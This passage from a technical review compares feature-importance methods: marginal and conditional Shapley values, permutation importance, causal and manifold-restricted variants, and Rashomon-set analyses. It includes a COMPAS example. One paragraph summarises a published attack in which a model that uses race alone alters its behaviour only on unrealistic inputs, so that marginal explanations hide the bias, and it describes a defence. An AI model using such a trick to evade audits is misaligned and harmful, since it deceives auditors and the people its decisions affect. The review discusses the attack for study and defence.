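Here $a_j$ is the feature's lowest value, and $f_j'(t)$ is the slope of $f$ in that feature when the feature equals $t$. The feature's impact is the average absolute value of $\mathrm{PD}_j$. If $y = x_1^2 + x_2 + 100$ and both features range from 0 to 3, the curves are $x_1^2$ and $x_2$. Their average heights are 3 and 1.5, so $x_1$ has twice the impact of $x_2$. Importance is the same average, weighted by how common each value of the feature is.

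Their software, StratImpact, estimates the slopes by comparing cases that are similar in all the other features. They tested it by training models on only the highest-ranked features. For auction prices of bulldozers, a model trained on StratImpact's top feature had half the error of one trained on the feature that permutation importance and SHAP ranked first when applied to a random forest. On the other datasets, StratImpact mostly did about as well as the usual methods and occasionally did worse. Parr and colleagues accept that these tests provide only indirect evidence about impact, because the tests measure how useful the features are for prediction.

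The approach's software handles only numerical outcomes, and its computing time can grow with the square of the number of cases. The approach also depends entirely on how well it estimates the curves. For apartment rents in New York, the results for distances to different neighbourhoods varied a lot between subsamples, because many of these features have similar effects.

A more serious problem with the definition is that the impact depends on which end of the scale counts as the start. If we replace $x_1$ in the formula above with $3 - x_1$, the information is the same, but the impact of $x_1$ doubles from 3 to 6, which is four times the impact of $x_2$. A dataset that recorded a bulldozer's age instead of its year of manufacture could therefore give a different impact. Intrinsic importance does not change when someone reverses a scale, since the best predictor can undo the reversal.

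The disagreement between the Boston models is a good reason to define the quantity without a model, as Williamson and colleagues do, but a weaker reason to estimate the quantity without a model. Real data are noisy and rarely contain two cases that differ in only one feature, so any method needs a rule for which cases are similar enough to compare. StratImpact uses a decision tree as that rule, and Parr and colleagues describe the method as neither model-based nor model-free.

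## Whether to test a model on feature combinations that never occur

Shuffling one of two correlated features creates cases that nobody has recorded. The readings at the two snow stations differ by more than 1.34 units on about one real day in 370, but on about a third of days after an analyst shuffles the second station's readings. An analyst who uses marginal sampling evaluates the model partly on its predictions for such days. Conditional sampling avoids them by drawing a reading for the second station that fits the first station's.

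Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional Shapley values the standard form. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to marginal sampling.

### When a model's only feature has importance zero

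The fitted snow model, $0.9\,x_2$, uses only the second station. That station's permutation importance is 1.62 with marginal sampling and 0 with conditional sampling. The zero arises because $X_2$ carries no information about $Y$ beyond what $X_1$ contains. A conditional draw $\tilde X_2$ has the same relation to $X_1$ as the real reading, and it too is independent of $Y$ given $X_1$. Redrawing the reading therefore leaves the joint distribution unchanged:

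$$(X_1, \tilde X_2, Y) \overset{d}{=} (X_1, X_2, Y)$$

The expected loss stays at 0.44. The argument does not depend on the model, so the second station has a conditional importance of zero in every model fitted to these two features.

So the zero describes the data correctly, since a forecaster who has the first station's reading does not need the second. But it is useless as a description of the model. The first station's importance is also zero, so a technician would conclude that the model uses neither gauge, even though the model's loss is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for a constant forecast.

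Part of the trouble comes from measuring the loss. Conditional draws change the individual forecasts by about 0.55 on a typical day, but the resulting increases and decreases in squared error cancel. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that the rise in squared error equals the mean squared change in the predictions if the model predicts perfectly. The snow model does not predict perfectly, and the two quantities differ. The mean squared change is $0.9^2 \times 2 \times 0.19 \approx 0.31$ for the second station and 0 for the first. An analyst who wants to describe this model using only realistic readings could report these values instead of the rise in squared error.

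### A missing feature, loans and genes

Conditional Shapley values have the opposite fault, since they can credit features that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues found this in their mortality model, which uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. The marginal Shapley value of body mass index is therefore zero. When they included it in the conditional calculation, it received credit because it is correlated with features in the model, and the other features received less. The explanation thus depended on which extra features they included, even though the model was unchanged.

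One of their simulations uses a simpler model, $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, and a case in which every feature equals one. If the features are independent with mean zero and variance one, the Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If $X_2$ and $X_3$ have correlation $\rho$, conditional sampling gives them Shapley values of $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, which become more equal as the correlation grows.

Chen and colleagues then compared the two kinds of sampling on two practical tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each kind of sampling, then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. After each change they recorded the predicted log odds of default, the scale on which a logistic regression is linear. The log odds fell much faster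 with the ranking from marginal sampling.

That result follows almost directly from arithmetic. Resetting feature $j$ to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which is the feature's marginal Shapley value on that scale, so no other ranking could lower them faster. The experiment confirms that marginal values describe the program, but it does not show that applicants could follow the advice, since someone who earns more may also borrow more.

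The other task was to find the genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and created an artificial drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 genes and some noise. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, and both did better than chance. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, and like the snow learner it may keep the wrong one. Marginal sampling gives no credit to the genes the lasso drops, while conditional sampling gives them credit for their correlation with the genes the lasso keeps.

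They also fitted an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients and so tends to spread weight over correlated features. Marginal values for the Elastic Net recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values for the lasso, and about as many as conditional values for the lasso. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

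This comparison shows that the sampling method alone does not determine the target. A biologist can use marginal sampling to learn about genes if the learner has already spread the credit among correlated features. But then some of the spread comes from the penalty. In the snow example, the river follows only the first station, yet adding 0.5 times the sum of squared coefficients to the squared error makes $0.48\,x_1 + 0.31\,x_2$ the best linear model, however many days the learner has seen. This is acceptable for a biologist who wants a list of candidates for further experiments and can tolerate some false ones, but not for someone who wants to know which of two correlated features carries the information.

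### How flexible models extrapolate

All of these models are linear, so they respond to a feature in the same way everywhere. But a flexible model can behave almost arbitrarily where it had no training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019) made this their main argument against marginal sampling in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. In their example, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column makes it predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

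They show how this misleads in a small simulation. The outcome depends only on $X_1$, $X_2$ is strongly correlated with $X_1$, and they train a random forest on 200 cases. Each tree divides the feature space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome in each one. The training data contain no cases with a high $X_1$ and a low $X_2$, so the rectangle that covers this empty corner must also cover a region with data. In some trees that region contains cases in which both features are high, and in others cases in which both are low. The forest averages the trees, so its prediction in the corner depends on $X_2$ as well as $X_1$. Shuffling $X_2$ moves many cases into such corners, which changes their predictions and makes $X_2$ look important although it is irrelevant to the outcome.

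Neural networks had a different problem. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind, and the networks' predictions differed from one another much more in the corners of the feature space that contained no data than among the real cases.

In a larger test they used ten features and the equation

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0\,X_6 + 0.5\,X_7 + 0.8\,X_8 + 1.2\,X_9 + 1.5\,X_{10} + \varepsilon$$

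Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and only $X_1$ and $X_2$ could be correlated with each other. When they were independent, linear models, forests and networks all ranked the features correctly. When their correlation was 0.9, linear models still ranked the features correctly, but forests and networks ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above $X_9$, which has a larger one. The error therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible learner.

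Whether the importance given to $X_2$ is an error depends on what the interpretation is meant to describe. The forest responds to $X_2$ in the corners of the feature space that contain no data, so the importance describes the forest correctly. It is wrong as a description of the equation that generated the data, which is what Hooker and Mentch compared it with. The networks disagree because of variance in the learning algorithm, and marginal sampling magnifies the disagreement by testing them where they differ most.

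They propose conditional sampling and several ways of retraining the model, for example after removing the feature. These methods agreed with one another, but they did not restore the ranking by coefficients either. They ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ lower because each can partly replace the other.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated this test and used conditional draws and the true equation to calculate what they call the ground truth for $X_1$. It is 0.167 when the features are independent and 0.033 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9. Even with the correlation, shuffling gave values near 0.167 for linear models and neural networks, and they count these values as wrong. Yet 0.167 is the exact marginal importance of $X_1$ in the true equation, $2 \times 1^2 \times \tfrac{1}{12}$, whatever the correlation. Only the forest, whose values rose further, shows a clear extrapolation error. Both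 0.167 and 0.033 describe the data generating process, so choosing to interpret that process does not determine which value is right.

Their analysis of Boston house prices is better evidence of harm. A linear regression with products of features explained 92% of the variance in test data. With unrestricted shuffling, the share of land zoned for large plots had an importance of about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. With restricted shuffling, its importance fell to 0.72. For a house worth 8,800 dollars, the marginal Shapley value of the tax rate was 448,000 dollars. The calculation included a predicted price of about minus one million dollars, which the regression would produce only for a house with an absurd combination of features.

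The random forest did not have this problem because it predicts averages of prices in the training data, so its predictions cannot fall outside the range of those prices. Borgonovo and colleagues recommend checking for the problem by comparing the distribution of predictions before and after shuffling.

### The case for realistic inputs

Extrapolation is a reason to distrust marginal sampling. Another argument for conditional sampling comes from the definition of $v(S)$ in a Shapley value as the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. Someone who reads deep snow at one station expects deep snow at the other, and the expected prediction should reflect that. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) note in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that the conditional expectation is the best guess of the model's prediction under squared error. Marginal sampling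 gives the same number if the features are independent, but they rarely are.

The choice between conditional and marginal sampling can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of bank customers' transactions. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under conditional sampling lowered it most under marginal sampling. They trust the conditional result more because their method came closer to the true values in simulations. However, they defined the true values by conditional sampling, so the simulations can't show which kind of sampling is right. The experiments by Janzing and colleagues had a similar weakness, because they defined the true values in a way that favored marginal sampling.

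Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add that two models should have identical explanations if their predictions are identical on the data manifold, the region of feature combinations that actually occur. Conditional values meet this requirement, but marginal values do not. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Its marginal value for sex was zero, while its conditional values were similar to those of the original network.

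In another test, they generated cases with 20 features that normally agree with one another, and made 1% of the cases outliers by reversing the first five features. An outlier detector found these with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest values to the reversed features. Marginal values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often. Marginal sampling combines parts of different cases, which creates new outliers and obscures what was unusual about the original one.

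This test is more persuasive than the simulations of Aas and colleagues, because its standard of correctness doesn't come from either formula. But its task is unusual, because an outlier detector is meant to flag combinations that break the normal pattern. Drawing features without regard to that pattern is bound to distort its results.

Frye and colleagues also prove that conditional Shapley values describe the data if the model is optimal. Let $f_0(x)$ be the true probability that $Y = 1$ given all the features. Then

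$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f_0(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] = P(Y = 1 \mid X_S = x_S)$$

The right-hand side of the equation contains no model. They checked the equation on survey data about drug use, using ten yes-or-no features to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and divided the gains in accuracy among the features. The result agreed with the conditional values from a single forest.

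Conditional values can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. For the optimal snow predictor, $x_1$, on a day when both stations read one unit above average, the conditional values are 0.55 for the first station and 0.45 for the second. The second station gets almost half the credit because its reading is informative by itself, even though it adds nothing to the prediction once the first is known.

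### Why an auditor may want unrealistic inputs

A model may later receive inputs that never occurred in its training data, because a clerk mistypes an age, an applicant invents an income, or an avalanche buries a snow gauge. If the second gauge sticks at zero while its neighbour reads two units above average, the forecast depends on how the model behaves for a pair of readings that was absent from the training data. The agency can tell that this gauge matters to the forecast from its marginal importance of 1.62, but not from its conditional importance of 0.

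By the same reasoning, if changing the entry for sex barely affects the altered census network's output, the marginal value of zero is correct, even though the network's outputs for men and women still differ almost as much as the original's did.

A harder objection is that a model can be built to deceive such tests. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. The attacker takes a model that decides real cases entirely by a sensitive feature, such as race, and changes its behaviour only on unrealistic cases. Marginal sampling relies heavily on unrealistic cases, so race gets no credit. The marginal values are still averages of what the model does, but largely over inputs that no applicant would submit. Even an auditor who cares only about the fitted model therefore has to decide which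 inputs to include.

Readers may also find marginal explanations easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each unknown feature separately, which breaks even more correlations than ordinary marginal sampling. This rating is not evidence that the explanations were correct.

### Causal and manifold-restricted Shapley values

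Two proposals try to keep the advantages of both kinds of sampling. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the idea of setting a feature, but apply it to the world. Janzing and colleagues had considered changing a number in the program's input, which leaves the other inputs alone. Heskes and colleagues ask what would happen to the other features if someone changed the real quantity:

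$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

The formula looks the same as before, but $do$ now lets a change in one feature affect the features it causes. In the example, the model is $\beta x_2$, which does not use $X_1$. Both features have mean zero, and the average of $X_2$ given $X_1 = x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The table shows the credit that $X_1$ receives.

| How the features are related | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
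|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
| Something else causes both | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |

The causal values assign credit to an unused feature only if changing it would change a feature that the model uses. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with bicycle rentals on two days in October and December 2012, both at about 13 degrees. The model predicted about 6,100 rentals for one day and 6,200 for the other. The marginal values were nearly the same on both days and assigned most of the credit to temperature. The causal values also assigned credit to the season, which affects temperature, so they differed between the October day, which was cool for the season, and the December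 day, which was mild.

Unlike the other methods, this one requires the analyst to supply at least a partial causal order of the features and to say whether correlated features affect each other or share a cause. It can also still use impossible inputs. For example, the same weather determines the snow at both stations, and shovelling snow at one does not change the other, so the causal values equal the marginal ones and are computed from the same unrealistic pairs of readings.

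Taufiq and colleagues deal with that problem directly. They draw values as in marginal sampling but discard any combination outside a region $\mathcal Z$ of realistic cases:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in \mathcal Z\big]$$

In practice, a classifier that recognises unrealistic cases can define the region $\mathcal Z$. Changes to the model outside $\mathcal Z$ then do not affect the explanation, so the attack described above fails if the classifier is good enough.

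In the snow model, restricting sampling to realistic pairs of readings gives credit to the first station, which the model ignores, because discarding unrealistic pairs brings back some of the correlation that marginal sampling had removed. Suppose that $\mathcal Z$ contains all pairs of readings no more than one unit apart, which covers 97.5% of real days. When both stations read one unit above average, the first station gets a credit of 0.33. If the region covers 99.7% of real days, the credit is 0.25. It is 0 with no restriction and 0.405 with conditional sampling. The credit therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundary, and neither the model nor the data determines where it should lie.

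### What naming the target leaves open

Specifying what an interpretation is about resolves much of this dispute. An explanation is of no use to a rejected borrower if it attributes the decision to a feature the lender's program ignores, and a biologist has little use for a zero that reflects an arbitrary choice by the lasso. Sarpong and Commey stress that marginal and conditional Shapley values agree only when the features are independent, so most datasets have no single Shapley value for each feature. Even once the target is specified, an auditor has to choose a range of inputs, and a scientist has to decide whether to measure the information in a feature by itself or the information it adds to other features.

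Estimation is a further problem, which remains even when everyone agrees that conditional sampling is right. Nobody knows the conditional distribution of real features, so the analyst has to estimate it. Suppose an analyst draws second-station readings with an estimated correlation $r$ in place of the true 0.9. The station's importance in the fitted model becomes

$$2 \times 0.9 \times (0.9 - r) = 1.8\,(0.9 - r)$$

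With $r = 0.9$ the importance is 0, the correct conditional value, and with $r = 0$ it is 1.62, the marginal value. With $r = 0.8$ it is 0.18, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the second station adds information to the first. For two normally distributed features the risk of this mistake is small, because a hundred days of data are usually enough to estimate the correlation to within about 0.02.

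Exact Shapley values for 28 features involve about 268 million subsets of features, each with its own conditional distribution. In a simulation with ten skewed features, Aas and colleagues tried five ways of estimating these distributions. The resulting Shapley values differed from the true conditional values by an average of 0.20 to 0.53, depending on the estimator, compared with 1.18 for marginal sampling. The worst estimator's error was therefore more than twice the best's, but less than half that of marginal sampling.

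On the Boston data, however, Borgonovo and colleagues got conflicting results for the zoning feature from two methods of restricted shuffling. Both methods assume that the features are jointly normal once each has been rescaled. One predicts a feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. The other replaces the feature with a knockoff, an artificial copy designed to have the same correlations. Their theory implies that both methods should give the same importance if the assumption holds and the model predicts perfectly, but they gave 0.72 and 54. The marginal result was 220, and someone who rejects it as an artefact still has to decide which of the other two to believe.

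The size of such errors is also hard to report. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, two current software packages for calculating conditional Shapley importances, shapr and xplainfi, provide no confidence intervals with established coverage. Marginal sampling has an advantage here because it needs only the recorded feature values and no model of how the features depend on each other.

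One way to avoid the choice is to rewrite the model in terms of independent underlying factors, as Chen and colleagues suggest, because both kinds of sampling agree for such factors. With the snow gauges, one could use the first station's reading and the part of the second station's reading that the first does not predict. On the day when both read one unit above average, the fitted model's forecast of 0.9 then divides into 0.81 for the first station and 0.09 for the unpredicted part of the second. Starting from the second station instead gives the second station the whole 0.9, so the result still depends on a choice, now of which station to start from.

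Treating correlated features as a group works better. If an analyst shuffles the two stations' readings together, every pair is one that really occurred, and there are no other features it could conflict with. The pair's importance is 1.62 in the fitted model and 2.00 for the optimal predictor, with either kind of sampling. Aas and colleagues add up Shapley values within clusters of correlated features for a similar reason, and Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain. However, the technician would still not know from the pair's importance which gauge to repair.

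## Whether accurate prediction carries a finding from the model to the data

Quite different models can predict almost equally well, so a model's accuracy does not guarantee that the features it relies on matter in the world. Scientists often argue that it does, because a model that predicts well must have picked up something true about the data. But *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that researchers who each examine only one of these models can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data.

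The snow gauge example shows how large the conflict can be. The river's flow follows the reading at the first station, so the best possible model is $x_1$, which has a squared error of 0.25 and explains 80% of the variance in the flow. The other two models in this table each have a squared error of 0.30 and explain 76%.

| Model | Squared error | Permutation importance of $X_1$ | Permutation importance of $X_2$ |
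|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0 |
| $0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$ | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| $1.5\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$ | 0.30 | 4.35 | 0.45 |

An analyst could not choose between the last two models by their errors, yet the first station is nearly eight times as important in one as in the other. Both rely on the second station, which the optimal predictor ignores. The two stations' readings are so similar that moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the forecasts on real days.

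Whether a finding about an accurate model carries over to the data depends on how far the model falls short of the best attainable loss, which can't be determined from accuracy alone. A model that explains 90% of the variance may be far from optimal if the process has almost no noise, while one that explains 10% may be as good as any model can be if the process is very noisy.

### The range over all good models

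Fisher and colleagues respond to this problem by studying all the good models at once. They start from a class of models $\mathcal F$, such as all linear models, and a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ that predicts well. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the reference model:

$$\mathcal R(\epsilon) = \big\{ f \in \mathcal F : \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X))] \le \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f_{\text{ref}}(X))] + \epsilon \big\}$$

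The Rashomon set is named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Model reliance, a ratio form of permutation importance, describes one model. Algorithm reliance compares the two models that one algorithm fits with and without a feature. Model class reliance is the range of model reliance across the Rashomon set, and it doesn't depend on which algorithm picked a model from the class.

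If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on it. Among linear snow models with an error of at most 0.30, importance, again measured as a difference, ranges from 0.55 to 4.35 for the first station and from −0.02 to 0.45 for the second. So every good linear model relies on the first station, but some don't rely on the second.

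This conclusion depends on $\epsilon$. The best model without the first station, $0.9\,x_2$, has an error of 0.44, which is 0.19 above the optimum. Once $\epsilon$ reaches 0.19, the set includes that model and the first station's range includes zero. This 0.19 is also the station's intrinsic importance, the rise in the lowest attainable loss when the station is unavailable. In general, a feature's range includes zero when $\epsilon$ is at least the feature's intrinsic importance, provided the class contains the best model without the feature. An analyst who accepts a large loss of accuracy will therefore find few indispensable features.

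Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary program for predicting arrests, whose scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, were public. They used records of 3,373 defendants to predict the violent-crime score from two groups of features. The first group was race and sex, and the second was age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony. Their model class consisted of flexible, regularised models that compare each defendant with 500 others. They set $\epsilon$ to 10% of the cross-validated loss.

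| Measure (1 means no reliance) | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Algorithm reliance | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex raised the reference model's loss by 9%, and would raise the loss of any good model in the class by at most 56%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race, sex and their proxies play at most a modest role in the score and matter less than the other group of variables. Studying the whole class provides the upper limit, which is needed because a 9% rise in one model does not show how much another good model might rely on race.

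Extending findings about these models to COMPAS requires assuming that the class contains at least one good model that relies on the features as much as COMPAS does, counting COMPAS's reliance on proxies missing from the data. Fisher and colleagues call this a nearly correct model class. The assumption is weaker than requiring the class to contain COMPAS itself, but nobody can verify it without access to the program.

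They tested the idea on a known process with two correlated features, fitting only linear models although the true function was curved:

$$f_0(x) = x_1 - \gamma x_1^2 + 2x_2 - \gamma x_2^2$$

With $\gamma$ up to 0.3, intervals for model class reliance contained the true function's reliance as often as intended. Ordinary bootstrap intervals from single fitted models began to fail at 0.3, and from 0.4 both kinds failed. In every setting, at least 95.9% of the class intervals contained the class's own range, so the failures arose mostly because no good linear model had the true function's reliance. Larger samples generally made the errors worse by narrowing the intervals around the wrong values. The class intervals gave extra protection but were typically two to four times as wide as the ordinary ones.

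### Counting the good models

A range of importance values does not distinguish models at the edge of the Rashomon set from those at its centre, and the set can change greatly from sample to sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from one artificial dataset of 124 cases. The number of good decision trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. One feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, which suggests that the feature is dispensable, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that every good tree relies on it.

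They therefore combine the two sources of variation. For each bootstrap sample $b$ they find the Rashomon set $\mathcal R_b$, work out the share of its models in which feature $j$ has importance of at most $k$, and average the shares:

$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{\big|\{f \in \mathcal R_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}\big|}{|\mathcal R_b|}\right]$$

Here $\phi_j(f)$ is the feature's importance in model $f$. The result is a distribution of importance values, which an analyst can summarize with an average or an interval.

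In simulations with four known processes, the method separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, as did four of the competing methods. Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether intervals from one training set contained the true function's importance in 500 new datasets. Their method's intervals did so 95% of the time, while each competitor they tested had at least one feature for which its intervals almost always missed.

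The theoretical link from the models to the data assumes the inference in dispute, that if the good models' losses are close to the true function's, their feature importances are close too. This assumption fails if one feature is an exact copy of another, because any mixture of the two then predicts equally well. If the features are only similar, the assumption can hold, but the importances may approach the true ones slowly as the models' losses approach the true function's. Reducing the permitted excess error of the snow models a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, narrows the range of the first station's importance only tenfold, to between 1.81 and 2.19.

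Donnelly and colleagues used the method to look for genes associated with high levels of HIV in infected cells. From 74,031 cells of two donors, they selected 14,614, half with high levels and half with low, and fitted sparse decision trees, which use few splits. LINC00486, a gene that no earlier work had connected with HIV, ranked highest, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. A plausible mechanism is that the gene can activate a protein complex known to regulate HIV. Three other genes on their list were already known to be connected with the virus.

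The 78.4% is the share of good trees that use the gene, averaged over bootstrap samples, not the probability that the gene matters in the cell. In the snow gauge example, if we weight all good linear models equally by volume in coefficient space, as Donnelly and colleagues suggest for continuous classes, the second station has positive importance in 86% of them, however small $\epsilon$ is, although it adds nothing to the first. Its average importance does shrink to zero with $\epsilon$, so the average is a safer guide than the share above zero. Sparse trees can omit a gene, which makes their share more informative than the one for linear models. Still, the range of importance for LINC00486 included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, so in nearly every sample some good tree did not use it. The result shows only that most good trees use the gene, although Donnelly and colleagues present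 it as evidence that the gene is necessary for good models.

Finding every good model is hard, and analysts can do it for only a few classes, such as sparse trees and linear models. Recent work has made it faster and has measured how many models one needs. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares importance rankings from the single best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000. On a bank dataset, the single tree's ranking had a correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, slightly worse than a random order. With 100 trees, the correlation was 0.64. On a diabetes dataset, the correlation was already 0.71 with one tree. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects 1,000 good logistic models with at most ten features each, from artificial data with 1,000 correlated features. In some of these models, feature 599 replaced feature 600 and had a similar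 importance score, which suggests that the two are nearly interchangeable. An analyst who saw only one selected model would have missed this.

### Features that nobody recorded

All good models of a dataset can also agree because they lack the same information. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, illustrate this with a FICO credit dataset of 10,459 people. When the share of a person's accounts with a balance was the only feature, every good model relied on it to predict repayment. After they added other features, the interval for its importance included zero. A finding about the population therefore always depends on which features the models were given.

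An analyst can try to bound a feature's importance in the function that also uses the unrecorded features $U$. If we hold $U$ fixed at some value, that function becomes a model of the recorded features alone. If all such models belong to the chosen class and the analyst can name an upper limit for their losses on the recorded data, a Rashomon set with that limit contains all of them. The range of importance over this set, with allowances for sampling error and for differences between the groups that $U$ defines, then contains the feature's importance in the function that uses $U$.

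The intervals reached their intended coverage in experiments on four datasets, but Donnelly and colleagues gave the method the true values of the loss limit and the difference between groups. With real data, an analyst has to guess both.

In the credit data, they examined the External Risk Estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best tree misclassified 29% of people, and every nearly optimal tree relied on the score. Once they raised the loss limit to 32%, the range of reliance included zero, even assuming that the groups did not differ. They conclude that other features could easily replace the score, which is more than the analysis shows. An interval that includes zero means that the data cannot rule out a replacement, and only measuring a candidate such as income would show whether it works.

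### How much error matters

Zhao and Williamson connect importance in fitted models with intrinsic importance by an exact formula. Let $\hat\psi_j$ be the leave-one-covariate-out importance of feature $j$, the expected loss of $\hat f_{-j}$ minus that of $\hat f$. Under squared error, where a model's excess loss is its mean squared distance from the optimal predictor,

$$\hat\psi_j - \psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f_{-j} - f_{0,-j})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f_0)^2\big]$$

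The importance in the fitted models is thus too high by the reduced model's excess error and too low by the full model's.

Suppose the full snow model is $0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$, with an error of 0.30, and both reduced models are optimal. The importances of the two stations are

$$0.44 - 0.30 = 0.14, \qquad 0.25 - 0.30 = -0.05$$

The intrinsic values are 0.19 and 0, so both results are too low by 0.05, the full model's excess error. With 1,000 test days, the 95% interval for the first station runs from about 0.12 to 0.16. It contains the correct value for the fitted models but excludes the intrinsic value, which describes the river.

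Two poor models can give the correct importance if their excess errors happen to match, because only the difference between those errors affects the result. A plausible importance therefore doesn't prove that the models are good.

Permutation importance is more sensitive than refitting to a small excess error in the full model. For the same full model, it gives the irrelevant second station an importance of 0.45. With refitting, the error in the importance is at most the full model's excess error, provided the reduced model is optimal. The error in permutation importance can be proportional to the square root of the excess error, which is much larger than the excess error when the latter is small.

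De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, also prefer refitting when the goal is to learn about the data generating process. They argue that methods that replace a feature's values always penalise a model for losing a feature it uses, even if the feature is irrelevant to the process, while a refitted model can learn to predict without it. Conditional sampling also avoids this fault, although they claim that only refitting does. It gives the second station an importance of zero in every snow model.

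### When the two kinds of importance agree

The formula also shows when the fitted models' importance is close enough to the intrinsic value for a confidence interval to cover both. Zhao and Williamson prove this for an ensemble method that Luqin Gan, Lili Zheng and Genevera Allen proposed in 2022. The method trains many small models on minipatches, random subsets of both the cases and the features. For each case, the full prediction is the average prediction of the models that did not train on that case. The reduced prediction averages only those models that also lacked the feature in question. No model needs retraining, and every case is used for both training and testing.

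The resulting importance describes the ensemble, because the full prediction averages models with and without the feature. If each minipatch contains one snow station, half the models predict $x_1$ and half predict $0.9\,x_2$. Their average, $0.5\,x_1 + 0.45\,x_2$, is almost the model in the last example and also has importances of about 0.14 and −0.05.

The theorem says that in large samples the minipatch estimate and the estimate of intrinsic importance have the same distribution around the intrinsic value. Its conditions are:

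- Both the full and the reduced predictions approach their optimal predictors faster than $n^{-1/4}$.
- The difference between their losses, case by case, approaches the difference for the optimal predictors.
- Each method gives valid intervals for its own target. For the ensemble, this requires among other things that no minipatch has too much influence and that there are enough of them.
- The difference between the optimal losses varies from case to case.

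The last condition fails for features that add nothing, and so does the usual interval for intrinsic importance. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the irrelevant features that a scientist would most like to rule out.

Zhao and Williamson tested how well the agreement holds with 1,000 cases and 60 independent features. The outcome was binary, with log odds of $2X_1 - 2X_2$, and the other 58 features were noise. The intrinsic importance of $X_1$ was 0.0710. They ran 200 simulations with several learners and compared minipatch estimates with estimates from the sample-splitting method of Williamson and colleagues for intrinsic importance.

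| Learner | Learner-specific importance | Minipatch estimate (average) | Minipatch intervals containing 0.0710 | Intrinsic estimate (average) | Intrinsic intervals containing 0.0710 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (correct) | 0.0708 | 0.0692 | 92.0% | 0.0720 | 88.0% |
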